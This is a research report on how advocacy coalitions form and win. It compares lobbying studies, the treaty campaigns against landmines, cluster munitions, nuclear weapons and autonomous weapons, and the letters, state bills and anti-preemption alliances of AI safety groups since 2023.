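These counts give only a rough idea of the evidence. A hypothesis tested on 50 groups counts as much as one tested on 1,000, and a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Several hypotheses often come from the same article, so they are not independent tests. Journals may be more likely to publish hypotheses that the data support. The review omits books, including Hula's, and most of the sociological research on movements. None of the 80 articles used QCA, which might show whether similarity matters mainly when an issue is obscure, or whether weakness matters mainly when opponents are strong.

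### Do coalitions win?

Researchers disagree about whether coalitions help groups get the policies they want. Dwidar lists four studies that found no connection or a negative one, and five that found coalitions had more influence. Hojnacki's results suggest one reason for the disagreement. If groups form coalitions mainly when the opposition is strong, coalitions will fight harder battles and may lose more of them, even if lobbying in a coalition raises the chance of winning by, say, ten percentage points on every issue.

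| Opposition | Won by groups lobbying alone | Won by groups in coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 54 of 90 (60 percent) | 7 of 10 (70 percent) |
| Strong | 4 of 20 (20 percent) | 24 of 80 (30 percent) |
| All issues | 58 of 110 (53 percent) | 31 of 90 (34 percent) |

Comparing only the totals would make coalitions seem to reduce a group's chances. Dwidar's *Power to the Partners* avoids part of this problem by comparing coalitions with one another. Over seven years she recorded the behavior of more than 1,700 coalitions and 20,000 organizations that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice in American politics. She compared the coalitions' membership, money, messaging and goals to see what distinguished those that succeeded.

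Successful coalitions brought together organizations with different backgrounds and specialties, and their structure helped members learn from one another and adapt. These two traits mattered more than money and political openings, though those mattered too. Some of these coalitions were formal and long-lived. Others, such as the Coalition Against Religious Discrimination, had changing members and reunited for one campaign after another. A formal organization therefore seems less important than the right mix of partners and a way of working they can return to.

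The groups Dwidar studied had good reason to look for partners. She cites research by Dara Strolovitch, which found that only 25 percent of social and economic justice organizations employed lobbyists, compared with 54 percent of mainstream interest groups. Fewer than 30 percent of the justice organizations had legal staff, compared with 50 percent of the mainstream groups.

Dwidar is interested in coalitions that change government policy or defeat proposals they oppose. Her examples include the Kansas vote on abortion, the repeal of a federal rule on gasoline with 15 percent ethanol, and the return of federal student grants to people in prison after a decades-long ban. Wins like these are easy to recognize, but the coalition's contribution is harder to judge. Many policy decisions are also less clear-cut, such as when an agency accepts two of a coalition's six suggestions. In such cases,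 a coalition that asks for little will appear more successful than one that asks for a lot. Diverse coalitions may do well partly because their members can agree only on modest demands.

Wiebke Marie Junk, who studies lobbying in Europe, found in 2019 that diverse coalitions were more likely to succeed on salient issues, but not on other issues. One possible reason is that politicians who expect voters to notice a decision want to know that many kinds of people support it. On a technical rule that few people follow, a letter signed by both unions and employers may impress an official less than a detailed memo from one expert group. Diverse coalitions also have to settle their members' differences, and ORS Impact's review found that coalitions of similar groups coordinate more easily and sometimes get more participation.

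If Junk is right, Dwidar's finding may not hold for every kind of lobbying. Social justice campaigns often concern contested issues such as abortion and policing, where a wide range of supporters is especially helpful. Groups that lobby on technical rules may do as well with a few partners who have relevant expertise as with a broad alliance.

### Lobbyists and protesters

Political scientists who study lobbying and sociologists who study protest have reached some similar findings. Strong opponents bring lobbying groups together much as threats bring movement groups together. Third parties that link potential allies helped coalitions form in all three tests that Pritoni and colleagues counted, and sociologists also consider such brokers important. In both lobbying and protest, groups with no spare resources seem less able to join coalitions.

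The clearest difference between lobbying and movement coalitions is how much their members need to agree. Van Dyke and McCammon's analysis of movement coalitions found that congruent ideologies were critical, but the evidence on lobbying supported only seven of 11 hypotheses about political similarity. This could be because most lobbying coalitions want one change to one bill. Lobbyists can often agree on a paragraph and then each lobby their own contacts. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that looser coalitions need less agreement, which would predict this difference. Trade associations may also have fewer beliefs to disagree about.

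Researchers in the two fields also mean different things by "competition". Zald and McCarthy wrote about groups that want the same thing and compete for the same supporters' money, while Holyoke wrote about groups that want different things and compete over what a law will say. A committee chair can end a conflict over a law by forcing a compromise, but can't settle which of two environmental charities a donor will choose. Pritoni and colleagues group competition for resources with other pressures from a group's environment under "external challenges", so we can learn little from the ten successes in 16 tests about whether rivalry over donors discourages alliances.

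The two fields also tend to study different decisions. Most lobbying research examines whether a particular group joined a coalition, while much protest research examines whether a coalition formed at all. A strong opponent could make each group more eager to join without making it more likely that someone will convene them. Joining can also take very different amounts of effort. Attending a rally takes an afternoon, but an interest group can join a lobbying coalition by approving the use of its name. In the health coalitions that Heaney and Leifeld studied, only about one member in four was a leader, and counting the names on a membership list would give all members equal weight.

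## How did campaigns to ban weapons unite competing NGOs?

Campaigns for treaties against particular weapons combine protest with lobbying. Their members march and collect signatures, but they most need to persuade diplomats. A nongovernmental organization (NGO) joins by endorsing a short demand, much as an interest group joins a lobbying coalition, and a small committee runs the campaign. NGOs have built four large coalitions of this kind since 1992. Three won treaties, and the fourth, against autonomous weapons, suffered a setback in November 2026.

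### Mine clearers and human rights lawyers

The six organizations that founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992 had encountered landmines through different work. Two American groups, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, had documented mine injuries in Cambodia. France's Handicap International fitted victims with artificial limbs. Germany's medico international ran health projects in poor countries, and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation worked with people wounded in war. The British charity MAG, then called the Mines Advisory Group, had been clearing mines since 1989.

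Mine-clearance groups and advocacy groups competed for some of the same money. A government with a budget for landmines could fund the clearing of a Cambodian field this year, or research and conferences that might lead to a ban much later. Clearance groups also needed good relations with the armies that had laid the mines. HALO Trust, another British clearance charity, stayed out of the campaign and concentrated on clearance. The founders also had to agree on which weapons to oppose. Some German campaigners wanted to include anti-vehicle mines, which would have turned more armies against the proposal.

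Their joint call asked governments to stop using, making, stockpiling and trading antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. It also asked for an international fund for mine clearance and victim assistance. A clearance charity could sign without weakening its own appeal to donors, and the treaty later strengthened that appeal by requiring states to clear mined land. In Levi and Murphy's terms, clearance charities had a selective incentive.

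Any NGO that endorsed the call could join. Members kept their own names, staff and donors, and national campaigns chose their own tactics. The six founders formed a steering committee and later enlarged it, and Jody Williams of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation coordinated the work. By 1997 the campaign had more than 1,000 member organizations in about 60 countries. Most members had no vote on day-to-day decisions, so the campaign avoided the assembly problem that Unidad Social had in Chile.

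Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 its review conference agreed only on tighter rules for using mines. Canada then invited states that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the CCW, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, the campaign could reject them quickly because its members had all agreed to seek a ban without exceptions. On December 3 and 4, 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts.

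### The quarrel over the Nobel Prize

In October 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize jointly to the campaign and to Williams, splitting about $1 million equally between them. Because the campaign was a network with no legal registration, it could not simply deposit its half in a bank. The award also raised the question of who had the right to speak for the campaign and take credit for its success, which the short demand had not settled.

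The sharpest conflict was between Williams and Bobby Muller, the head of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Muller had hired her in 1991 to start the campaign, and his foundation had paid her salary. The Washington Post reported their falling-out in March 1998 under the headline "The Nobel Prize Fight". The dispute was reportedly over money, credit and control. Williams had stepped down as coordinator that February and become one of the campaign's ambassadors. The foundation built up its own Campaign for a Landmine Free World, which musicians supported with benefit concerts.

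Most members had little to fight over, since the campaign's half of the Nobel Prize money, divided equally among 1,000 organizations, would have given each about $500. But the prize could bring the few people and groups at the center donors, invitations and influence for years. Zald and McCarthy wrote that movement organizations compete for symbolic dominance, and a Nobel Prize confers a lot of it at once. The committee also split the prize between one person and a coalition of a thousand groups, which would probably have caused resentment even among friends.

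The campaign survived the rivalry. It appointed a new coordinator and, in 1998, created Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether states keep their promises. Member groups in many countries did the research, which gave them regular joint work after the treaty. The rivalry fits Staggenborg's finding that groups return to old rivalries once the pressure eases, but the campaign's response shows that a coalition can limit the damage by quickly finding a new task.

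### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. These were the first withdrawals in its history, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Poland's took effect on February 20, 2026. Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined in the same two years, so membership fell by only two, to 162. The withdrawals matter more than that small drop suggests, because the five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus and may lay mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the campaign's report that Poland is moving to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines.

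Ukraine remains a member of the treaty but has used mines against Russian forces. Its government has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts consider impermissible, according to Global Rift. Landmine Monitor reports that mines and other explosives left over from fighting killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual toll since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of this toll to the new use, production and acquisition of mines.

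The campaign responded by publishing these figures and urging every state to reject mines in all circumstances. Its director, Tamar Gabelnick, cited Lebanon as a country that had joined during a conflict and said the withdrawals "do not define the treaty". The campaign's strongest argument is still that mines mostly harm civilians, who made up 84 percent of the casualties whose status the researchers could establish. That argument did not persuade governments that feared an invasion, so a threat that unites NGOs can also drive away the states whose support they need.

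### A second coalition for cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people decades later. NGOs launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague in November 2003. Its founders included Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and several other groups from the landmine campaign. Creating a separate coalition instead of expanding the landmine campaign's demand let groups join either one. Organizations again joined by endorsing a joint call, and a steering committee with co-chairs from member NGOs directed the work.

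The members at first disagreed about whether to seek a total ban. Some thought a few designs could be acceptable if the small bombs reliably destroyed themselves, while others wanted to prohibit the whole category. Their first call asked states to stop using, making and trading cluster munitions until they had solved the humanitarian problems. It was short enough for both sides to sign, and it put the burden of proof on the armies. As evidence of failed bombs accumulated, especially after Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, the coalition moved toward a ban.

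The CCW again failed to agree on a treaty. Norway invited willing states to separate talks in 2007, and governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. A narrow demand had helped the NGOs unite, but states wrote the final text. The convention exempts some weapons that carry fewer than ten bombs, if each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. The coalition also had to accept a clause that lets member states take part in military operations with countries that still use cluster munitions.

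The two campaigns combined their staff and governing structures in 2011 but kept separate names. This saved them from maintaining two offices for many of the same members. Gabelnick now directs both, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists the organization as a founding member of both coalitions. Such a near-merger of secretariats is rare among movement organizations. It was probably easier because the campaigns wanted different treaties and had never competed for the same victory.

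In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty. The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* gives 112 full members, while Human Rights Watch's figure of 124 seems to include states that have signed but not ratified. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a member. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine.

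According to the coalition, a freeze on American foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted clearance work, notably in Southeast Asia, and later grant cuts reduced capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq (The National, *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026). Clearance charities may now want the coalition to put more effort into defending aid budgets, while advocates may want it to concentrate on stopping further treaty withdrawals. These aims are compatible, but the same staff have to work on both.

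The treaty's members met in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026. According to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*, they agreed on 43 actions for 2027 to 2031, including recruiting more members and securing more predictable funding. Timor-Leste signed a declaration that it intended to join.

### Nuclear weapons: small steps or a ban

Many organizations had long been working on nuclear disarmament when the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in Melbourne in 2007. Its founders came from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors that had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, and from the federation's Australian affiliate. The Abolition 2000 network had been campaigning for a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons since 1995. Arms control organizations, many of them in Washington, worked for more limited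 measures, such as a ban on nuclear tests and agreed cuts in the American and Russian arsenals.

These groups disagreed over whether a treaty was worth having if the countries that own the weapons didn't join. Supporters of step-by-step arms control argued that such a treaty would remove no warheads and might divert attention from agreements that could. Supporters of a ban answered that the nuclear powers had used the gradual approach to delay disarmament for decades. They pointed to the landmine treaty, which had made mines harder to justify even though the United States, Russia and China had never joined.

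ICAN first favored a comprehensive convention with rules for dismantling the nuclear powers' arsenals and verifying the process. Around 2012 it moved to a simpler demand, a treaty making nuclear weapons illegal, which other states could negotiate without the nuclear powers. A peace group, a church and a medical association could endorse this without agreeing on how to verify disarmament. Organizations became partners by supporting the campaign's aim, and a steering group of partners guided a small staff in Geneva. ICAN had 468 partners in 101 countries when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

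The new demand did more to unite supporters of a ban than to reconcile them with arms control groups. Some arms control specialists came to see the two approaches as complementary, but many stayed out of the campaign or remained doubtful. Mine clearers had found their own program in the call to ban mines, but arms control specialists could not find theirs in the new call because it partly criticized their program. The short demand allowed people who disagreed about details to cooperate, while those who disagreed about strategy could continue their own work.

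In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. At the end of 2026 it had 75 full members and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so ICAN and its partners also press banks and pension funds to stop investing in the companies that make the weapons.

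The treaty's first review conference, a five-day meeting, opened in New York on November 30, 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that nuclear risks were rising and urged more countries to ratify, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February without a replacement. Both camps now have a weaker case, because the gradual approach has lost its main remaining agreement and the ban binds no country that has nuclear weapons. ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, rejected the idea that governments can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly.

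VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that members of the nuclear ban treaty affirm it complements the older Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty against nuclear tests. That position gives arms control groups more reason to cooperate than a claim that the ban replaces their work would.

### Stop Killer Robots and the veto in Geneva

NGOs formed Stop Killer Robots in late 2012 and launched it publicly in London in April 2013 to campaign against weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Its early steering committee included Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace group PAX, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group made up largely of academics. Human Rights Watch provided the coordinator in the campaign's early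 years. NGOs join by supporting the campaign's call, and more than 300 now belong, according to *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report compiled by Head Topics.

The founding groups had different worries. The robotics researchers doubted that a machine could reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Others objected to letting a machine decide to kill anyone, even if it made no mistakes. Some members also opposed remotely piloted drones, which were at the center of public debate in 2013. The campaign left these drones out of its demand and asked for a preventive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It later moved to a treaty that would prohibit some systems, especially those that target people, and regulate the rest so that humans keep meaningful control. The new demand was closer to what many governments might accept, but a mixture of bans and rules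 is harder to explain to the public.

Talks on these weapons have taken place under the CCW since 2014. An expert group finished its work in September 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the group's final text a sufficient basis for starting negotiations. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for talks on a legal instrument. At the CCW review conference in Geneva the following month, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

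Russia first objected to the participation of observers, including civil society groups, and much of the week's discussion moved behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a philanthropic fund, and favors binding rules.

| Stage | What states were considering |
|---|---|
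| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
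| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Any of the CCW's 128 members can still block the outcome, and the strongest objections come from powerful states that already have the weapons.

Officials and campaigners disagreed about the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the campaign calls it a "watered-down mandate", and Human Rights Watch also criticizes it. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also works on AI safety,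 urges states to take the issue to another forum.

There is precedent for leaving the CCW. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a Guardian report, notes that the CCW has produced no new weapons law in 30 years and that states went elsewhere to ban cluster munitions. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each had a treaty text within about 18 months of a failed CCW review conference, and each had a government ready to host the talks, first Canada and then Norway. Leaving the CCW would remove Russia's veto but would probably also leave the main military powers outside the treaty. Campaigners would then face the same choice between a strong text and wide membership that divided the nuclear movement.

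### Which weapons become a campaign

Other weapons have had critics but no comparable coalition. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), an article on weapons norms, and *"Lost" Causes* (2014), a book on which issues advocacy networks take up. She used interviews, focus groups with practitioners, and maps of the links among organizations. She found that the best-connected organizations in weapons campaigns, including Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, acted as gatekeepers. Others regarded an issue as serious when these organizations took it up, but if they declined, its supporters struggled to be heard.

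According to Carpenter, staff considered the amount of harm, but also whether an issue fit their existing work, what their partners would think, and whether they trusted the people proposing it. Small groups therefore had to persuade a few busy professionals before they could persuade a government. These professionals had reason to be cautious, because an organization that supports every worthy proposal can't do much for any of them.

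Autonomous weapons are one of her main cases. Robotics scholars and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, but the large NGOs did little about the issue for several years. Many people thought it sounded like science fiction, and there were no victims to photograph. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and the public campaign began five months later. Over those years, the issue's standing among NGOs changed much more than the technology did.

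Opponents of depleted uranium, a dense metal used in some armor-piercing ammunition, formed an international coalition in 2003, the same year the Cluster Munition Coalition formed. They did not win the same support from the central organizations, and they have no treaty. Carpenter's account would explain this, but so might the evidence, since scientists have disputed how much illness depleted uranium causes, while the injuries from cluster bombs are plain to doctors. We can't tell from this comparison how much the central organizations were influenced by the quality of the evidence and how much by their relationships with the people presenting it.

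Small arms were difficult for another reason. Guns kill far more people than mines, but police forces and armies use them legally, so few members of the International Action Network on Small Arms wanted to ban them outright. NGOs had founded the network in the late 1990s, partly on the model of the landmine campaign. Its members worked on illegal trade, domestic gun laws, export controls and the disarmament of former fighters. In 2001 governments agreed on a UN program of action that was not legally binding. The network later helped to promote a treaty on the arms trade, but it never had a demand as simple as "ban landmines".

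### Do the campaigns fit the four conditions?

Political opportunities explain when these campaigns began much better than threats do. The end of the Cold War made governments more willing to discuss mines, and Canada and Norway later offered places to negotiate. The threats were much older. Mines had been killing civilians in Cambodia and Angola for years before the landmine campaign began in 1992, and nuclear weapons had threatened everyone for more than 60 years before ICAN. The NGOs were also not in danger themselves. Threats are more prominent in research on protest coalitions. Groups can start opposing a bill without an ally in office, but campaigners who need a treaty have to find governments willing to write one.

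The evidence on ideology supports Van Dyke and Amos's suggestion that loose coalitions can work with limited agreement. Members shared a concern for civilians but didn't need a common view of war, so pacifists could work with veterans. The steering committees, which had to make many joint decisions, were much smaller and consisted mostly of people with similar aims. ICAN's short demand attracted groups with different reasons for wanting a ban, but it could not bring in those that thought a ban was the wrong strategy.

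Joining cost an ordinary member almost nothing, but a few central organizations had to pay for coordinators, research and travel. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation did this for the landmine campaign, and Human Rights Watch for the campaign against autonomous weapons. Sympathetic governments and foundations also contributed. An organization that pays for a coordinator gains influence over the campaign, and the quarrel after the 1997 Nobel Prize suggests that it may also expect a share of the credit.

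Brokers are the explanation that best fits all four campaigns. Human Rights Watch helped found three of them. Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, also helped start Stop Killer Robots through the Nobel Women's Initiative. Thomas Nash coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition and in 2011 co-founded Article 36, a British organization that joined the steering groups of both ICAN and Stop Killer Robots. These people already knew how to write a call for a ban, which diplomats to approach and which NGOs kept their promises.

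The same ties may explain why the four campaigns look so similar. Their founders copied a design that had worked, so the campaigns are not four independent tests of it. Relying on familiar partners can also exclude newcomers, as the robotics scholars found before 2012.

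## What coalitions have AI safety organizations formed since 2023?

AI safety organizations, the nonprofits that try to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, have worked together mostly on open letters, campaigns for state bills and, since 2025, an effort to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. They have not built anything like the landmine campaign.

Individuals rather than coalitions signed many of the best-known letters, so the signers' employers committed no money, staff or supporters. Organizations commit a little more when they sign a letter themselves, because each has to decide to attach its name to a demand. They commit much more when they sponsor a bill, because they help write it and spend months lobbying for it.

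### Statements signed by individuals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Anyone could sign online, and some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter. No major laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government ordered one.

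Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the earlier letter, it proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies the letter had asked to stop. In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments were already worried about AI after the success of ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much the statement contributed to the summit.

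Two statements in 2025 made more specific demands. One, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviors of AI that they would prohibit everywhere. Three research and policy groups, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, organized it, and the journalist Maria Ressa announced it during the UN General Assembly in September. More than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organizations signed at the launch, which makes it the closest of these statements to a coalition.

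A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. Early signers included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 100,000 people later signed.

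No government has adopted the ban, and no agreement on red lines had appeared by early December 2026. The closest agreement is the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, which six governments and ten AI companies joined. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

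Employees of AI companies have also written letters. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. Another employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Trump has dismissed such calls as "negative forces".

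### State bills

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside organizations that propose it and work for its passage are its sponsors. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had three sponsors in 2024:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety;
- Encode Justice, a youth-led group that now calls itself Encode AI;
- Economic Security Action California, which works mainly on economic inequality.

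The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Musk, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes.

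Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their 2025 report recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. Encode AI and Economic Security Action California sponsored it together with the Secure AI Project, a newer policy group. Encode describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as a central figure behind the law. He had previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and its rules on liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year to the day after his veto.

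The coalition thus won with a weaker bill after losing with a stronger one. The same groups were involved, but unlike the year before, they had a report from the governor's own advisers that supported their main demands.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and Encode was among its advocates. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after the legislature agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought it closer to SB 53. It still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

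Illinois had enacted its own law, SB 315, by September 2026, with Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen as lead sponsors. Results elsewhere were mixed. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required safety protocols and incident reports, but he plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

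On September 3, 2026, the five lead sponsors of the frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California spoke together as a group for the first time. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked every frontier laboratory to join a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which their laws don't require. The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves, and outsiders would verify it. It would hold back more capable systems until safety research had caught up. The legislators said that the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could respond.

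The companies have since made joint commitments, but not the one the legislators asked for. On September 29, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. As these sources describe them, neither that accord nor the Paris call limits how fast the signers may develop AI.

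### The fight over a moratorium on state laws

Congress could undo what the state campaigns won by passing a law that overrides state laws on the same matter, which is called federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years.

In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) sent a letter asking the Senate to remove the provision. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names five advocacy groups among the letter's organizers: Encode; Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies for AI regulation; Common Sense, which works mainly on children and media; the Transparency Coalition; and Mothers Against Media Addiction. This coalition relied on resentment among legislators of both parties at losing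 power.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and senators had failed to agree on a compromise the day before. We therefore can't infer from the margin how much the advocacy groups contributed.

The idea returned in November 2025, when Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, convened more than 250 organizations to oppose it (*250+ Orgs to Congress*). The full list, in the group's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), ranges from national unions and Greenpeace USA to a campaign against one data center in Pine Island, Minnesota. Encode AI and The Alliance for Secure AI were among the few AI safety organizations that signed.

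The letter focused on discrimination, chatbots that harmed children, and decisions about rent and healthcare. The risks that most concern AI safety groups appear mainly in one sentence, a warning about "large-scale threats" such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons. Congress left preemption out of the final defense bill. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

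Supporters of preemption formed a coalition of their own. On January 28, 2026, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, and 42 other organizations wrote to Congress. The signers included technology trade associations, anti-tax groups, and 11 free-market think tanks that work mainly in the states. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks for a temporary, limited override of certain state laws while Congress writes a national framework. The signers argued that differing state rules raise prices and hurt small companies, and that a few states could set policy for the whole country. In March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard".

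### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

By the spring of 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the 2025 moratorium, was negotiating over preemption with Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the House effort for it. This made things harder for the groups fighting preemption, because Trahan was one of their allies.

On May 21, 47 organizations urged her to walk away and to promise publicly not to support a bill that preempted state law. The letter from The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and its partners, which included Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, praised her record on children's safety and warned that a deal would damage it. Many of the signers work against online abuse or represent parents who have lost children.

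Trahan and Obernolte released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in early June. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use them, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). On June 18 the Consumer Federation of America announced that it and more than 130 other groups had asked Congress to reject the draft. The groups asked instead for a national law that sets "a strong federal floor" on which states can build, according to the federation's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026).

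The difference between a floor and a ceiling matters most for states with stricter rules. If a federal law required companies to report serious incidents within ten days, a floor would override California's 15-day rule but leave New York's 72-hour rule in place, while a ceiling would override both.

The preemption proposals have become narrower since 2025.

| Proposal | State laws it would override |
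|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one |

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising it. They did not include the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had signed the January letter for preemption. The bill would leave in place state laws that protect minors and rules for companies that use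 AI rather than develop it. These exceptions addressed many of the concerns of the groups that had written in May, but not those of AI safety organizations, since state laws like the RAISE Act regulate developers, which the exceptions don't cover.

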